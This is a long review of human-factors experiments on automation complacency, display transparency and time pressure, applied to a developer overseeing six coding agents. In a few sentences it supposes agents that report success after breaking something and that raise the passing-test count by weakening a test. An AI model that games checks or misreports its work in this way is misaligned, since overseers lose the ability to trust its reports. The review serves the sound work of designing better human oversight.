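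Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe how an operator's checking of automation might change over time. Each correct result increases trust, and the operator checks less carefully. If nothing bad happens, the operator has even less reason to make the effort. A failure has the opposite effect, which the researchers expected to be much stronger than the effect of a single success.

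The experiment used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something went wrong, an alarm came on and an automated aid suggested a diagnosis. Participants could verify the diagnosis by clicking on readings, each of which stayed visible for 10 seconds. For most faults, this took two to four readings, and the most complex also required the participant to adjust the system and see what happened. The software logged every click.

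In the first experiment, 42 engineering students used one of three versions of the aid, and 14 worked without it. The aid was right 18 times in a row and then wrong. The researchers had told the students that it was not perfect and they should check it. While the aid was reliable, the students made 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex. This fits the cost-benefit rule, although the difference is small.

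When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students accepted it. Of the 14 who worked without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Manzey and his co-authors call accepting wrong advice a commission error. Most of the 18 did not make this error by failing to check, since 11 of them had opened every reading they needed. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, whereas those who missed it spent about the usual time and seem to have looked at the contradictory numbers without taking them in.

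The second experiment tested whether experiencing a failure of the aid changes later checking. All 88 students faced a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, but half had already seen one at the start. In between, the aid was correct either 5 or 20 times.

| | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary readings checked while the aid was correct (20-diagnosis groups only) | 92.0% | 97.4% |
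| Students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

Trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. The students checked more thoroughly throughout, so the failure seems to have changed their behaviour for longer than it changed their trust. After the final diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what each student had seen. Of the 11 who had accepted the wrong advice, 6 had not checked every necessary reading. The other 5 had checked them all, but only one could report the contradictory information correctly.

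Manzey and colleagues recommend exposing operators to failures during training. The results support this, although the difference in accepted errors comes from only seven people and the sessions lasted hours rather than months. For an operator of software agents, a comparable exercise would be a practice run in which one agent reports success but has broken something.

The longer run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference to the number of accepted errors. Among students with no earlier failure, six made the error after 5 correct diagnoses and three made it after 20. This doesn't fit well with the idea that complacency grows steadily, but each group had only 22 people.

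An alarm announced every fault in these experiments, so the students only had to decide how carefully to check. Nothing similar prompts the developer at 15:00, who must also decide when to look. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what happens after an operator opens a trace than of whether the operator will open it.

### When rare checking is sensible

One objection to the idea of complacency is that people should check reliable automation less often. If the agent in the earlier example had a 0.2% chance of a fault instead of 2%, a 20-second look would save 2.5 seconds on average. Skipping it would be a good use of the operator's time, even if the agent then failed.

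Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that researchers should judge complacency by comparing how often people look at a display with how often a well-informed operator would look. They should not infer it from a missed fault, because even a well-informed operator misses some faults that begin between looks or that a look doesn't reveal. If a look has a 0.7 probability of revealing a fault, the operator will miss three in ten faults on average even when looking at the right time.

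For example, suppose the developer looks at an agent every 12 minutes. If a look takes 20 seconds, it becomes worthwhile about 8 minutes after the last one, so the developer is checking too rarely. If it takes 40 seconds, including the time to find their place again in other work, checking every 12 minutes is too often. A researcher who knows only that the developer missed a fault cannot tell which case applies. The test requires estimates of the fault rate, the value of a look and the time it takes, and a record of when the developer looked. The researcher could also change the fault rate during the study, since a sensible operator should look more often as faults become more common.

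The life-support experiments instead used as their standard all the readings needed to verify a diagnosis with certainty. This standard does not measure whether that much checking was worth the effort. In the first experiment, students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, and kept opening most of the essential ones. Manzey and his co-authors regard this as a way of making checking more efficient.

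The lasting effect of an early failure may also be partly sensible. A simple way to estimate a failure rate from a short record is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 20 correct diagnoses, this gives an estimate of 1 in 22 (about 5%) if there were no failures and 2 in 23 (about 9%) if there was one. The students who had seen a failure had reason to think the aid was nearly twice as likely to be wrong, so their extra checking does not prove that the others were complacent.

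The students who opened the readings without taking them in are harder to defend. They spent time checking but got almost no benefit from it, perhaps because they were following the instruction to check without expecting to find anything. Comparing how often people looked would not detect this problem. In the first experiment, it would have counted 11 of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis as having checked properly.

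## How much the display shows and how it is arranged

Even when a display contains the evidence of a fault, the operator may still have to search for it, as in the life-support experiments. The difficulty of that search depends partly on the display's complexity, which has three sources.

Monitoring displays differ in how many items they show. The developer's status display has six rows of four fields, or 24 items, and each additional agent adds four. Displays also differ in where they put the items and how much the operator has to combine them. For example, a log can show 24 passing tests at 14:20 and 24 at 15:00 as two entries far apart, while a graph can show them as one flat stretch. Finally, displays differ in how much they explain an agent's goals, reasons and expected results in addition to what it is doing, which researchers call transparency.

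A display's transparency, number of items and layout are hard to vary separately, because explanations take up space. A row that explains why agent B is rewriting a function contains more text than one that reads "running". Most experiments on transparency therefore also change the number of items, and often the layout.

### Goals, reasons and projected outcomes

In 2014, Jessie Chen and her colleagues published the most widely used scheme for classifying how much a display explains about an agent. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model has three levels, which match Endsley's three levels of awareness. Level 1 covers what the agent is trying to do, level 2 why it does it, and level 3 what should happen as a result, how likely the agent is to succeed and how uncertain its information is (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017, *Agent Reasoning Transparency*). The levels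 are usually cumulative, so a level 3 display also shows the agent's goals and reasons.

For agent B at 15:00, a display at level 3 might read:

- Goal: make the payment tests pass.
- Reason: the function that adds up an order rounds every item, but the tests expect one rounding at the end.
- Projected outcome: 12 more tests should pass by 15:20.

B's goal and reason could be accurate and the developer would still not learn that C keeps changing the function back. B's projection would be wrong because it doesn't account for C's changes. The SAT model describes what an operator should know about one agent and its task, so it covers relations between agents only if the agent has information about them. It also gives the operator more to read. Six agents at three levels produce 18 statements, and the developer would have to compare B's with C's to discover the conflict.

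### The vehicle management task

Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia has repeatedly tested transparency with the same simulated task. A student looks at a map with a search area and two uncrewed vehicles, which may travel by air, land or water, and chooses the better one for a mission. Each vehicle has scores for the time it needs to reach the area, how easily others could discover it, and the fuel it uses, and lower is better for all three. A table shows the weight of each score, which changes between missions. The choice is easy when the weights are 80%, 10% and 10%, because one score nearly determines the answer, and harder when they are 45%, 45% and 10%, because the student has to consider two.

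Four symbols on the map represent conditions such as rain. One to three of them lie on a vehicle's path and change one of its scores, and the student can ignore the rest. A decision aid called the Recommender then proposes one vehicle as Plan A. The student has about 25 to 30 seconds to accept Plan A or choose the other vehicle, Plan B, and then learns which was right.

The Recommender is right in 80% of missions in some versions of the task and 75% in others. When it is wrong, it has missed a relevant condition, miscalculated a condition's effect, or both. It also makes harmless errors of this kind in 10% of the missions where its advice is right, so students can't simply reject Plan A whenever they notice a mistake.

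The low-transparency display shows the student only how the Recommender ranks the three capabilities, in a table with taller rows for the more important ones. The high-transparency display also shows which vehicle the Recommender rates as better on each capability, along with three bar graphs of its calculated scores. A symbol and a number above each bar show any adjustment the Recommender has made, and a green outline marks the better bar. The group treats the low version as roughly SAT level 1 and the high version as all three levels.

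An invented mission shows how this affects a student trying to catch an error. Suppose time has a weight of 80%. The aerial vehicle has a time score of 20 and the ground vehicle 24, but rain on the aerial vehicle's path adds 8, bringing its score to 28. The ground vehicle is the right choice because its score is lower, but the Recommender has missed the rain and proposes the aerial vehicle. With low transparency, the student has to find the rain on the map and do the addition. With high transparency, the graph shows a bar of 20 outlined in green next to a bar of 24, and the only sign of the error is the absence of a rain symbol. A student can spot this quickly by comparing the graph with the map, but the graph alone supports the wrong choice.

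### More right advice accepted, no more wrong advice caught

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students complete 100 missions with each display. The advice was right 75% of the time.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision (s) | 11.7 | 10.7 |
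| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one for wrong advice. These rates amount to 82.5 correct choices per 100 missions with low transparency and 86.5 with high. Almost all of the gain comes from students accepting right advice that they would otherwise have rejected. With either display, they followed about 7 of the 25 wrong recommendations.

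Signal detection theory, which describes how well people tell two kinds of event apart, offers a way to analyse this pattern. Let H be the proportion of right advice that students accept and F the proportion of wrong advice that they accept. The function z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

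A higher d′ means students are better at telling right advice from wrong, and a more negative c means they agree more readily. With low transparency, H is 0.86 and F is 0.28, so d′ is 1.08 + 0.58 = 1.66 and c is −0.25. With high transparency, H is 0.91 and F is 0.27, so d′ is 1.95 and c is −0.36. Tatasciore and colleagues calculated both measures for each student and then averaged them. By their method, d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15 and c fell from −0.25 to −0.39. Sensitivity can therefore improve even when students catch no more errors.

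The researchers caution that greater transparency may lead people to rely too much on wrong advice. The change in c alone doesn't establish this. When advice is usually right, a person who wants as many correct choices as possible should lean towards agreeing. Under the usual assumptions of the theory, and if both kinds of error cost the same, the best bias for advice that is right 75% of the time is

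c = ln(0.25 / 0.75) / d′,

which is −0.61 for the sensitivity students had with low transparency and −0.51 for high. The students leaned towards agreement less than this with both displays, and high transparency brought them closer to the best value. But if accepting wrong advice costs three times as much as rejecting right advice, the best value of c is 0, and the students agreed too readily with both displays. An operator whose agents can delete customer records is probably closer to that second case.

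### Confidence labels

About half the students in the same experiment also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the advice was right that often. Seeing the labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust.

The students did use the Recommender's confidence levels. They rejected 74% of wrong advice when the Recommender was somewhat confident but only 64% when it was highly confident. They also accepted slightly less of the correct advice when confidence was lower (87%, compared with 91%). These effects roughly cancelled out, and greater transparency did not change them.

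A label of 60% may also be of little practical use, since the advice is still more likely to be right than wrong and the student has to check it anyway. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with McGuirl and Sarter's experiment, in which pilots received automated advice about ice on the aircraft. Confidence information reduced automation bias in that experiment, but low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting all of it. Some reported doing so, which meant they also rejected the advice that was right.

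### Six experiments together

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two more experiments, with 73 and 88 students, in which the advice was right 80% of the time. The experiments mainly tested whether students would do better if they could choose the level of transparency, but also compared the two fixed displays.

That comparison gave weaker results than the 2024 experiment. In the first new experiment, high transparency raised acceptance of correct advice from 88% to 92%, but sensitivity and decision time did not change significantly. That experiment mixed high- and low-transparency missions at random and gave students a six-second preview of each mission, and either feature may have reduced the benefit. The second experiment dropped both. Students accepted more correct advice and decided faster with high transparency, but the overall effect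 on sensitivity was still not significant (p = 0.07).

Practice seems to have mattered in the second experiment. Students who started with high transparency did no better in their first 50 missions than those who started with low transparency. In the last 50 missions, students using high transparency were faster and more sensitive than those using low transparency. A new user of a detailed display may therefore get little from it at first, and a short trial could underestimate its value.

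The researchers then pooled these two experiments with four of their earlier ones, using a method that allows the true effect to differ between experiments. On average, high transparency led students to accept right advice more often, increased their sensitivity and trust, and reduced their decision time and workload. It did not lead them to reject wrong advice more often, and it made them more inclined to agree.

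The pooled result is more convincing than any single experiment because it includes the weak ones. But one group ran all six experiments, using one task and mostly inexperienced students. Participants judged one recommendation at a time, and a right answer was available on the screen. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bhaskara and co-authors on managing several unmanned vehicles, in which people given more transparency rejected wrong advice less often and had lower sensitivity.

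### Reasons and map information in a convoy

In two experiments that Wright and colleagues ran for the US Army Research Laboratory, the value of an explanation depended on what else people knew. In each experiment, 60 people supervised a convoy of three vehicles in a simulator while they watched camera feeds for threats and exchanged messages with a commander. An agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes over three missions, and 6 of the suggestions were wrong. The commander's messages contained the information people needed to recognize the wrong ones.

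Each experiment had three groups of 20. One group saw only RoboLeader's suggestion, another also saw the reason for it, and the third saw the suggestion, the reason and how many hours ago the underlying information had arrived. In the first experiment, the map marked possible hazards on the current route only. In the second, it also marked them on the alternative route, and the reasons were correspondingly longer.

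| Hazards on the map | Message | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice accepted | Decision time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current route | Suggestion only | 46% | 94% | 7.6 |
| Current route | With reason | 81% | 92% | 7.5 |
| Current route | With reason and age | 56% | 97% | 8.1 |
| Both routes | Suggestion only | 83% | 69% | 10.9 |
| Both routes | With reason | 85% | 68% | 12.5 |
| Both routes | With reason and age | 75% | 74% | 12.5 |

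In the first experiment, showing people a reason nearly doubled the proportion of wrong advice they rejected, without slowing them down. Adding the age of the information undid much of this improvement. Wright and her colleagues think the age was ambiguous and that ambiguity encouraged complacency. A person who reads that a report is four hours old still has to decide whether that makes it unreliable. The ASP dashboard avoids some of this difficulty by marking stale information, so the operator doesn't have to interpret a number. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 20 people and their scores varied widely.

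With hazards marked on both routes, people rejected most of the wrong advice even when it came without a reason, and adding reasons made no significant difference. They also rejected far more of the right advice than people in the first experiment and took longer over each decision. Among those who saw reasons, the average number of correct decisions fell from 15.9 out of 18 in the first experiment to 13.3 in the second.

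Calculating sensitivity (d′) from the group averages helps to explain this trade. For people who saw only the suggestion, d′ was about 1.4 in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second. The extra hazards on the map made these people more willing to refuse the advice, but hardly better at telling right advice from wrong. For those who saw reasons, d′ fell from about 2.3 to 1.5. Different people took part in the two experiments, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

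### Spoken reports from five drones

Bond, Glenister and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency*, found that more transparency increased workload without any clear benefit. Their 45 participants played a fishing game with five drones. Two obeyed spoken commands, and the other three reported on fish in the area. The game imitated some of the work of a tactical coordinator on a US Navy patrol aircraft.

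Each group of 14 to 16 people heard a different amount of detail. When a drone could not drop a line, the low-transparency group heard only "Error". The medium group heard that the error concerned deployment, and the high group also heard that the drone had run out of a particular bait. The high-transparency group had a significantly higher workload than the low group, especially in mental demand and time pressure. Situational awareness and fishing performance did not differ significantly.

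The high group caught no wrong fish, but Bond and colleagues suggest that it suffered from the constant stream of long spoken reports, because participants had to wait for a gap before giving a command. A screen would not have had quite the same effect, since people can skip text or return to it later. The experiment is therefore better evidence about spoken detail than about displays. Its groups were also so small that it could have missed a moderate improvement in awareness.

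### Professional operators

Tatasciore and colleagues report that studies with professionals in more realistic simulators have generally found that transparency improves performance. Their examples include work by Skraaning and Jamieson on nuclear power plant control and by van de Merwe and co-authors on ship navigation, though both also give designers reasons for caution.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2021) distinguish between explaining one automated component and making a whole work system transparent. A designer can add an explanation to a component fairly easily. Making a whole control room transparent may change who does which task and how the crew works together, which could affect performance in unexpected ways. Similarly, if a display for a team of software agents shows every agent's reasons, the developer may start approving individual design choices that the agents used to settle themselves,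 and have less time to follow overall progress.

Van de Merwe and colleagues (2024) examined transparency and situational complexity together. Tatasciore and colleagues cite this work when they advise caution about transparency for urgent decisions, which can arise in ship navigation.

Professionals also often use transparency to watch automation that is already acting and decide whether to step in, rather than to accept or reject a recommendation. The developer's position at 15:00 is closer to this than to the students' task.

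### Ecological interface design

The experiments above mostly tested adding information to displays. Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed for industrial plants around 1990, is mainly about how to arrange it. The designer first works out what the system is for and what constraints it must obey, including physical laws. The display then shows these constraints graphically, so that the operator can see when something breaks them without calculating it.

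Suppose water flows into a tank at 5 litres a second and out at 3. The tank should gain 2 litres a second, so if the level stays constant, either the tank is leaking or a sensor is wrong. On a conventional panel, all three readings may be within their normal ranges, and the operator discovers the problem only by subtracting outflow from inflow and comparing the result with the change in level. An ecological display could draw a line between inflow and outflow whose slope gives the expected change, next to the actual change. Unlike an alarm for one particular pipe, this display would show the mismatch even if the designer had not foreseen its cause.

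A display for the six agents could treat the deadline in the same way. At 15:00, 24 of the 40 tests pass, so an average of 8 more must pass each hour to meet the 17:00 deadline. A graph could show this required rate as a line next to the actual count, which has been flat since 14:20. Without reading the log or remembering an earlier number, the developer would see that the work has stalled.

But software projects have few constraints as dependable as the conservation of mass. The count of passing tests can rise because an agent has repaired the code or because it has weakened a test. Designers can instead use project-specific rules, for example that only one agent may edit a function at a time, or that a task can't start before its input exists. These rules have exceptions, and someone has to update them as the work changes.

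### Relations in place of separate statuses

A display can also show what passes between agents instead of each agent's status. But n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 15 pairs for six agents and 66 for twelve. As the number of agents grew, a table of every pair would soon become harder to read than the list of statuses it replaced.

Most pairs of agents are unrelated at any given moment, though. In the six-agent example, only four relations matter at 15:00: B with C, D with A, and E with each of B and C. A diagram with these four links could spare the viewer most of the inference that the status rows require. The link from A to D could show how long D has been waiting, and the link between B and C could show how often each has reversed the other's edits.

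A display of relations alone would not change if agent F crashed, because F has no link to any other agent. A compact list of statuses is therefore still necessary, but it can be less prominent than the links and the graph of passing tests.

None of the experiments described above isolates the effect of arrangement. In the vehicle task, the high-transparency graphs show the Recommender's calculation, but they also save students the arithmetic and put the two vehicles side by side. That could be why students decided faster even though the display contained more information. A researcher could test this by presenting the same facts in a list and in graphs.

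### When added detail helps

In the first convoy experiment, an explanation helped people catch wrong advice, but in the vehicle task it only helped them accept right advice. One likely reason is that the convoy operators could work out less on their own. Those who saw no explanation caught 46% of the wrong suggestions, about what guessing would achieve. An explanation gave them something definite to compare with the commander's messages. The students in the vehicle task could already work out the answer from the map, and caught 72% of errors with the simpler display. The second convoy experiment is consistent with this, because explanations stopped making a difference once the map gave people more information.

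Explanations are less useful for revealing what an agent has missed. The Recommender's graph cannot include rain that the Recommender has missed, and B's stated reasons cannot mention C's edits if B has no record of them. More detail from the same source can then make a wrong conclusion look better supported. To reveal the omission, the display needs information from another source, placed where the operator will compare it with the agent's explanation. For coding agents, the history of changes to the files is a good candidate because it records which agent reversed another's edits, regardless of what the agents report.

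The time it takes to read the detail also matters. Practised students made faster decisions with the graphs, while the fishing participants had to read sentences before they could act. A designer can test whether the detail is worth the reading time by planting faults in a trial run and recording how many the operators find and how quickly. The trial should also include agents that are working correctly, since the convoy operators with the fullest maps caught most of the errors but rejected nearly a third of the good advice.

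## What time pressure does to checking

Under the cost-benefit rule, a deadline can both make the time for a check harder to spare and increase the loss from a missed fault. Most experiments test only the first effect, because they shorten the time for a decision without changing the consequences of a mistake.

Researchers create time pressure by telling people to hurry or by setting a time limit, which may be the same for everyone or a fraction of the time each person takes when unhurried. *Time pressure and reward value’s influence on visual search performance and behavior*, an eye-tracking study in virtual reality, reviews earlier work on visual search and reports a consistent trade-off between speed and accuracy. This trade-off alone doesn't show much about how operators' checking changes, because they can lose accuracy by reading too quickly, by skipping things, or by accepting advice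 without reading anything.

### Ways of saving time

Suppose at 16:50 the developer has three minutes left to check six traces, each of which takes a minute to read properly. The developer could skim all six at double speed, read three properly, or accept each agent's own report that its work is finished.

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues list three common responses to a deadline. People process the same information faster (acceleration), give some information more attention than the rest (filtering), or ignore parts of it (omission). When filtering, they tend to drop what they think least important first. The paper also describes a tendency to stick to one familiar method, even when another would work better. Following an automated aid's advice also saves time, because a single rule replaces the whole search.

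These responses should leave different traces in an experiment:

| Response | What the person opens | Where the errors occur |
|---|---|---|
| Working faster | The same items, for less time each | Among items the person did open |
| Examining fewer items | Fewer items, often those that seem most important | Mostly among items left unopened |
| Following the advice | Few items or none | Wherever the advice is wrong |
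| Keeping to a familiar method | The same items in the same order, even after the situation changes | Where the old method no longer fits |

Without a record of what people opened, acceptance rates can still hint at whether they read too quickly or simply followed the aid. People who read too quickly get worse at telling right advice from wrong, so they accept less of the right advice and more of the wrong, while people who simply follow the aid accept more of both. The total number of correct decisions can fall in either case, so we can't use it to tell which happened.

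### Searching luggage through a small window

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that make people uncover an image piece by piece. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, asked 48 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, and analysed the results of 45. Each image appeared in full for 0.2 seconds and then turned grey. Participants then used the mouse to move a window that revealed about 6% of the image at a time, and the software recorded every part they uncovered. One group had 10 seconds per bag and the other had 5. Half of the 240 bags contained a weapon.

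| | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 90.4% | 83.7% |
| Average time for a correct decision (s) | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Image uncovered per second | 11.3% | 14.7% |
| Extra area uncovered when there was no weapon (percentage points) | 22.7 | 16.8 |

The last row reflects a difference in when people can stop searching. They can stop as soon as they find a weapon, but only a complete search can rule one out, so they uncover more of a harmless bag. On average they uncovered 27% of the image when there was a weapon and 47% when there was not. The deadline had no significant effect on the total area uncovered, but it narrowed the gap between the two kinds of bag. If people uncovered the same share of bags with weapons under both deadlines, the figures in the table imply that they uncovered about 50% of a harmless bag with 10 seconds and 44% with 5.

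The participants moved the window about 30% faster, which made up for part of the lost time, but they also examined less before declaring a bag safe. McCarley found a similar pattern in an eye-tracking experiment that Rieger and colleagues cite. People he told to put speed first inspected less of each X-ray and made fewer and shorter fixations.

There was also a sign of filtering. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. People with 5 seconds were 4.8 percentage points less accurate when the weapon was outside that quarter, while people with 10 seconds were equally accurate wherever it was. Looking first in the usual place did no harm when there was time to look elsewhere too. For the developer, the equivalent would be to start with the trace of whichever agent caused trouble last week.

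The deadline increased missed weapons more than false alarms. Accuracy fell by 9.4 points for bags with a weapon and by 4.0 for harmless ones. The shift towards misses may partly reflect the scoring, since the experiment counted a failure to answer in time as "no weapon".

 

For half of the bags, participants also had an automated aid that was right 85% of the time. The aid did not improve accuracy, which was 88.3% without it and 86.3% with it, and the deadline did not make people depend on it more. However, participants uncovered less of a harmless bag when they had the aid.

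Whether people should have relied on the aid depended on how much time they had. The aid alone had a sensitivity of 2.59. Across aided and unaided bags, people averaged 2.81 with 10 seconds but only 1.96 with 5. The hurried group missed about 15% of the weapons, whereas the aid missed 3% but raised false alarms on 27% of harmless bags. An airport that cares mainly about missed weapons would have done better using the aid alone than relying on the hurried group.

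### When an aid makes up for lost time

A more reliable aid can offset some of the harm from time pressure. Rieger and Manzey, in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, used the same uncovering method and had people search a simulated medical image for target letters. The time limit changed from trial to trial in one experiment and between blocks of trials in the other.

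Time pressure made people less sensitive when they worked without the aid, but not when they had a highly reliable one. People uncovered less of the image when they were short of time, and also when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey infer that people followed the advice without checking it thoroughly. But the person and the aid together did worse than the aid alone, with or without time pressure, so people must still have overruled some good advice.

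The timing of an aid's advice may matter too. In two luggage-screening experiments with limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds, Manzey and colleagues showed the advice either before or after people inspected the bag. Time pressure reduced performance with and without the aid when the advice came first, but only without the aid when it came afterwards. People using the aid again mostly did worse than the aid alone. For a coding agent, a comparable display would show the changed files and test results before the agent's own verdict, though nobody in these experiments had to understand anything as long as a trace.

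### Can a deadline improve results?

Stephen Rice and David Keller argued in 2009 that time pressure can improve people's performance with a highly reliable aid. They found that people with plenty of time tended to ignore the aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, people complied with it, and person and aid together did as well as the aid alone or better. An earlier conference paper, *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), belongs to the same line of work.

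A simple model shows when this could happen. Let a be the aid's accuracy, h the person's accuracy without it, and f the share of decisions in which the person just follows the aid. If people choose when to follow it without regard to whether it is right, then

accuracy of the pair = f × a + (1 − f) × h.

A deadline lowers h and may raise f. The table applies the formula to an aid that is right 95% of the time. The other numbers are invented.

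| Search | Time | Person alone (h) | Follows the aid (f) | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Plenty | 80% | 20% | 83% |
| Hard | Short | 60% | 50% | 78% |
| Hard | Short | 60% | 90% | 92% |
| Easy | Plenty | 98% | 20% | 97% |
| Easy | Short | 94% | 90% | 95% |

In the hard search, the deadline improves results only if people follow the aid in more than about two thirds of decisions. In the easy search, the deadline cannot improve results, because people with enough time already do better than the aid.

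This fits the later evidence fairly well. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) varied the time limit and the search difficulty, and found that complying under pressure helped less with easy targets than with difficult ones. The luggage aid with 85% accuracy could offer little gain, since people were right more often without it.

The medical search results are harder to reconcile with Rice and Keller's claim. The aid was highly reliable, and people searched less under time pressure, but people working with the aid never did as well as the aid alone. Rieger and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiments set much tighter time limits, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. That is plausible, and it would mean that the benefit occurs only under extreme deadlines.

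Even where the benefit exists, it is a poor argument for hurrying operators. If a person follows every recommendation, the pair is exactly as accurate as the aid alone. To do better than the aid, people have to reject its advice selectively, which requires some checking. The developer also has no accuracy figure, such as 95%, for an agent's reports that its work is finished, so they cannot know whether accepting those reports is a good rule.

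### Transparency with 12 seconds to decide

A display that explains its advice might reduce the need for a long search. Tatasciore and Loft tested this in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, using the vehicle management task and giving participants either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. The shorter limit was a constraint because correct decisions in the group's other 2024 experiment took about 11 seconds on average, so many would have taken longer than 12.

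With less time, people used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. High transparency improved accuracy, trust and perceived usability, but it did not reduce the effects of the shorter time limit. This is a reason to keep the detailed display for decisions of this length, but not to expect it to offset time pressure. Much shorter limits could give a different result, because people need time to read the extra detail.

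Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) note in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* that participants in this experiment detected fewer of the aid's errors under the shorter time limit. This drop in accuracy could mean that they followed the advice more readily, or that they tried to check it but misread the display. If they also accepted less of the correct advice, misreading would be the better explanation.

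### Numbers and shapes

The format of a display can determine how much a deadline hurts performance. Coury and Boulette (1992), in *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays*, trained 20 students to identify which of four states a simulated system was in, based on four variables. Half the students saw the variables as separate numbers, and the others saw a four-sided shape whose form depended on the same values.

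After training, the students worked under time limits set at 100%, 50% and 25% of the average time each had taken without a limit. They could still answer for half a second after the display disappeared.

| Limit | Numbers: display time (s) | Numbers: correct | Shape: display time (s) | Shape: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98% | – | 93% |
| 100% | 3.7 | 90% | 1.8 | 81% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 88% | 0.9 | 80% |
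| 25% | 0.9 | 58% | 0.6 | 73% |

Students read the shape about twice as fast as the numbers, a difference in actual time that the percentages don't show. With about 1.8 seconds, students shown numbers got 88% right and those shown the shape got 81%. With about 0.9 seconds, which was too little time to read all the numbers, those shown numbers got 58% right and those shown the shape got 80%.

The comparison at the tightest limit needs caution because the students with the shape may have had a looser deadline than the students with numbers. The reported 0.6 seconds for the shape is about a third of those students' untimed average, not a quarter.

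Errors also differed between the two displays. Students with the shape made most of their mistakes when the values lay near the boundary between two states, where the outline gave no clear answer. Students with numbers were about equally accurate on clear and unclear cases until the tightest time limit. At that limit, more than half of all errors with either display were failures to answer in time. Such failures suggest that a person was still working through the items, whereas a wrong answer suggests incomplete or inaccurate reading.

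Coury and Boulette recommend showing both formats. With a graph of passing tests, the developer could see at a glance that progress has stopped, and the exact counts would help in less obvious cases, such as a rise of one test in ten minutes. Nobody in the experiment saw both formats, so it doesn't show how people would divide their time between them.

The limits also seem to have hurried people more than necessary. At the 100% setting, students with numbers had 3.7 seconds but gave their correct answers after 2.2 seconds on average. That average is low partly because a limit removes the slowest answers, and practice may also have lowered it. But accuracy had already fallen from 98% to 90%, so some students probably rushed when they had time left.

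### Turning to automation for help

In most of these experiments the advice appeared whether or not people wanted it, but Boussemart and colleagues let people decide when to ask for it. Their participants, mostly students at MIT, matched missiles to missions in a planning task and could use an algorithm that produced a valid but usually imperfect plan. The analysis covered 16 of the 18 participants.

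Each participant did two five-minute scenarios. In one of them, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the priorities of the missions, leaving 90 seconds to replan. The odds of making more calls to the algorithm were twice as high in that scenario (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Neither overall performance nor the common sequences of actions people used to build a plan differed significantly between the scenarios.

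Boussemart and colleagues attribute the extra calls to time pressure. However, the new orders also made the existing plan outdated, which gave people a reason to request another one even with time to spare. A fairer test would reverse the priorities in both scenarios and change only the time left.

In interviews afterwards, several people said they should have used the algorithm after the orders changed but had felt too pressed to think of it. Some had refused to use it because they expected to do better by hand. The best result under pressure came from someone who asked for the automatic plan and then changed one pair of assignments. This person used the algorithm for most of the work and kept a little time for a correction, but this is only one case.

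Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied reliance among professionals. Their 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again with an AI system's prediction in view. Half of the estimates in each round had a 10-second countdown. The researchers measured reliance as

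reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|),

where "first" is the unaided estimate. Someone who first answered 30%, saw a prediction of 50% and then answered 40% would score 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

The rise is smaller than it may sound, and part of it could be noise. The formula ignores direction, so a person who moved from 30% to 20%, away from the prediction of 50%, would still get a reliance score of 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25. People rarely give the same estimate twice, and a countdown probably makes their estimates less consistent, so measured reliance could rise even if nobody paid more attention to the AI. In a separate regression, the weight on the AI's prediction also rose, from 0.41 to 0.48, but inconsistent first estimates could affect that result too.

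Greater reliance on the AI was not necessarily a mistake. The average error in unaided estimates was 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, the average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. Experts have some reason to give more weight to another source when their own estimates become less accurate.

In the harmful cases, an expert had been on the correct side of a 25% threshold and then followed a wrong prediction across it. These cases made up 7% of aided estimates in both conditions (19 of 280 in each). Their average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without, and Rosbach and colleagues interpret the larger error with the countdown as more severe automation bias. With so few cases and a standard deviation of about 20 points, this difference could easily arise by chance. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that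 pressure in a real laboratory usually comes from the number of cases, not from a countdown.

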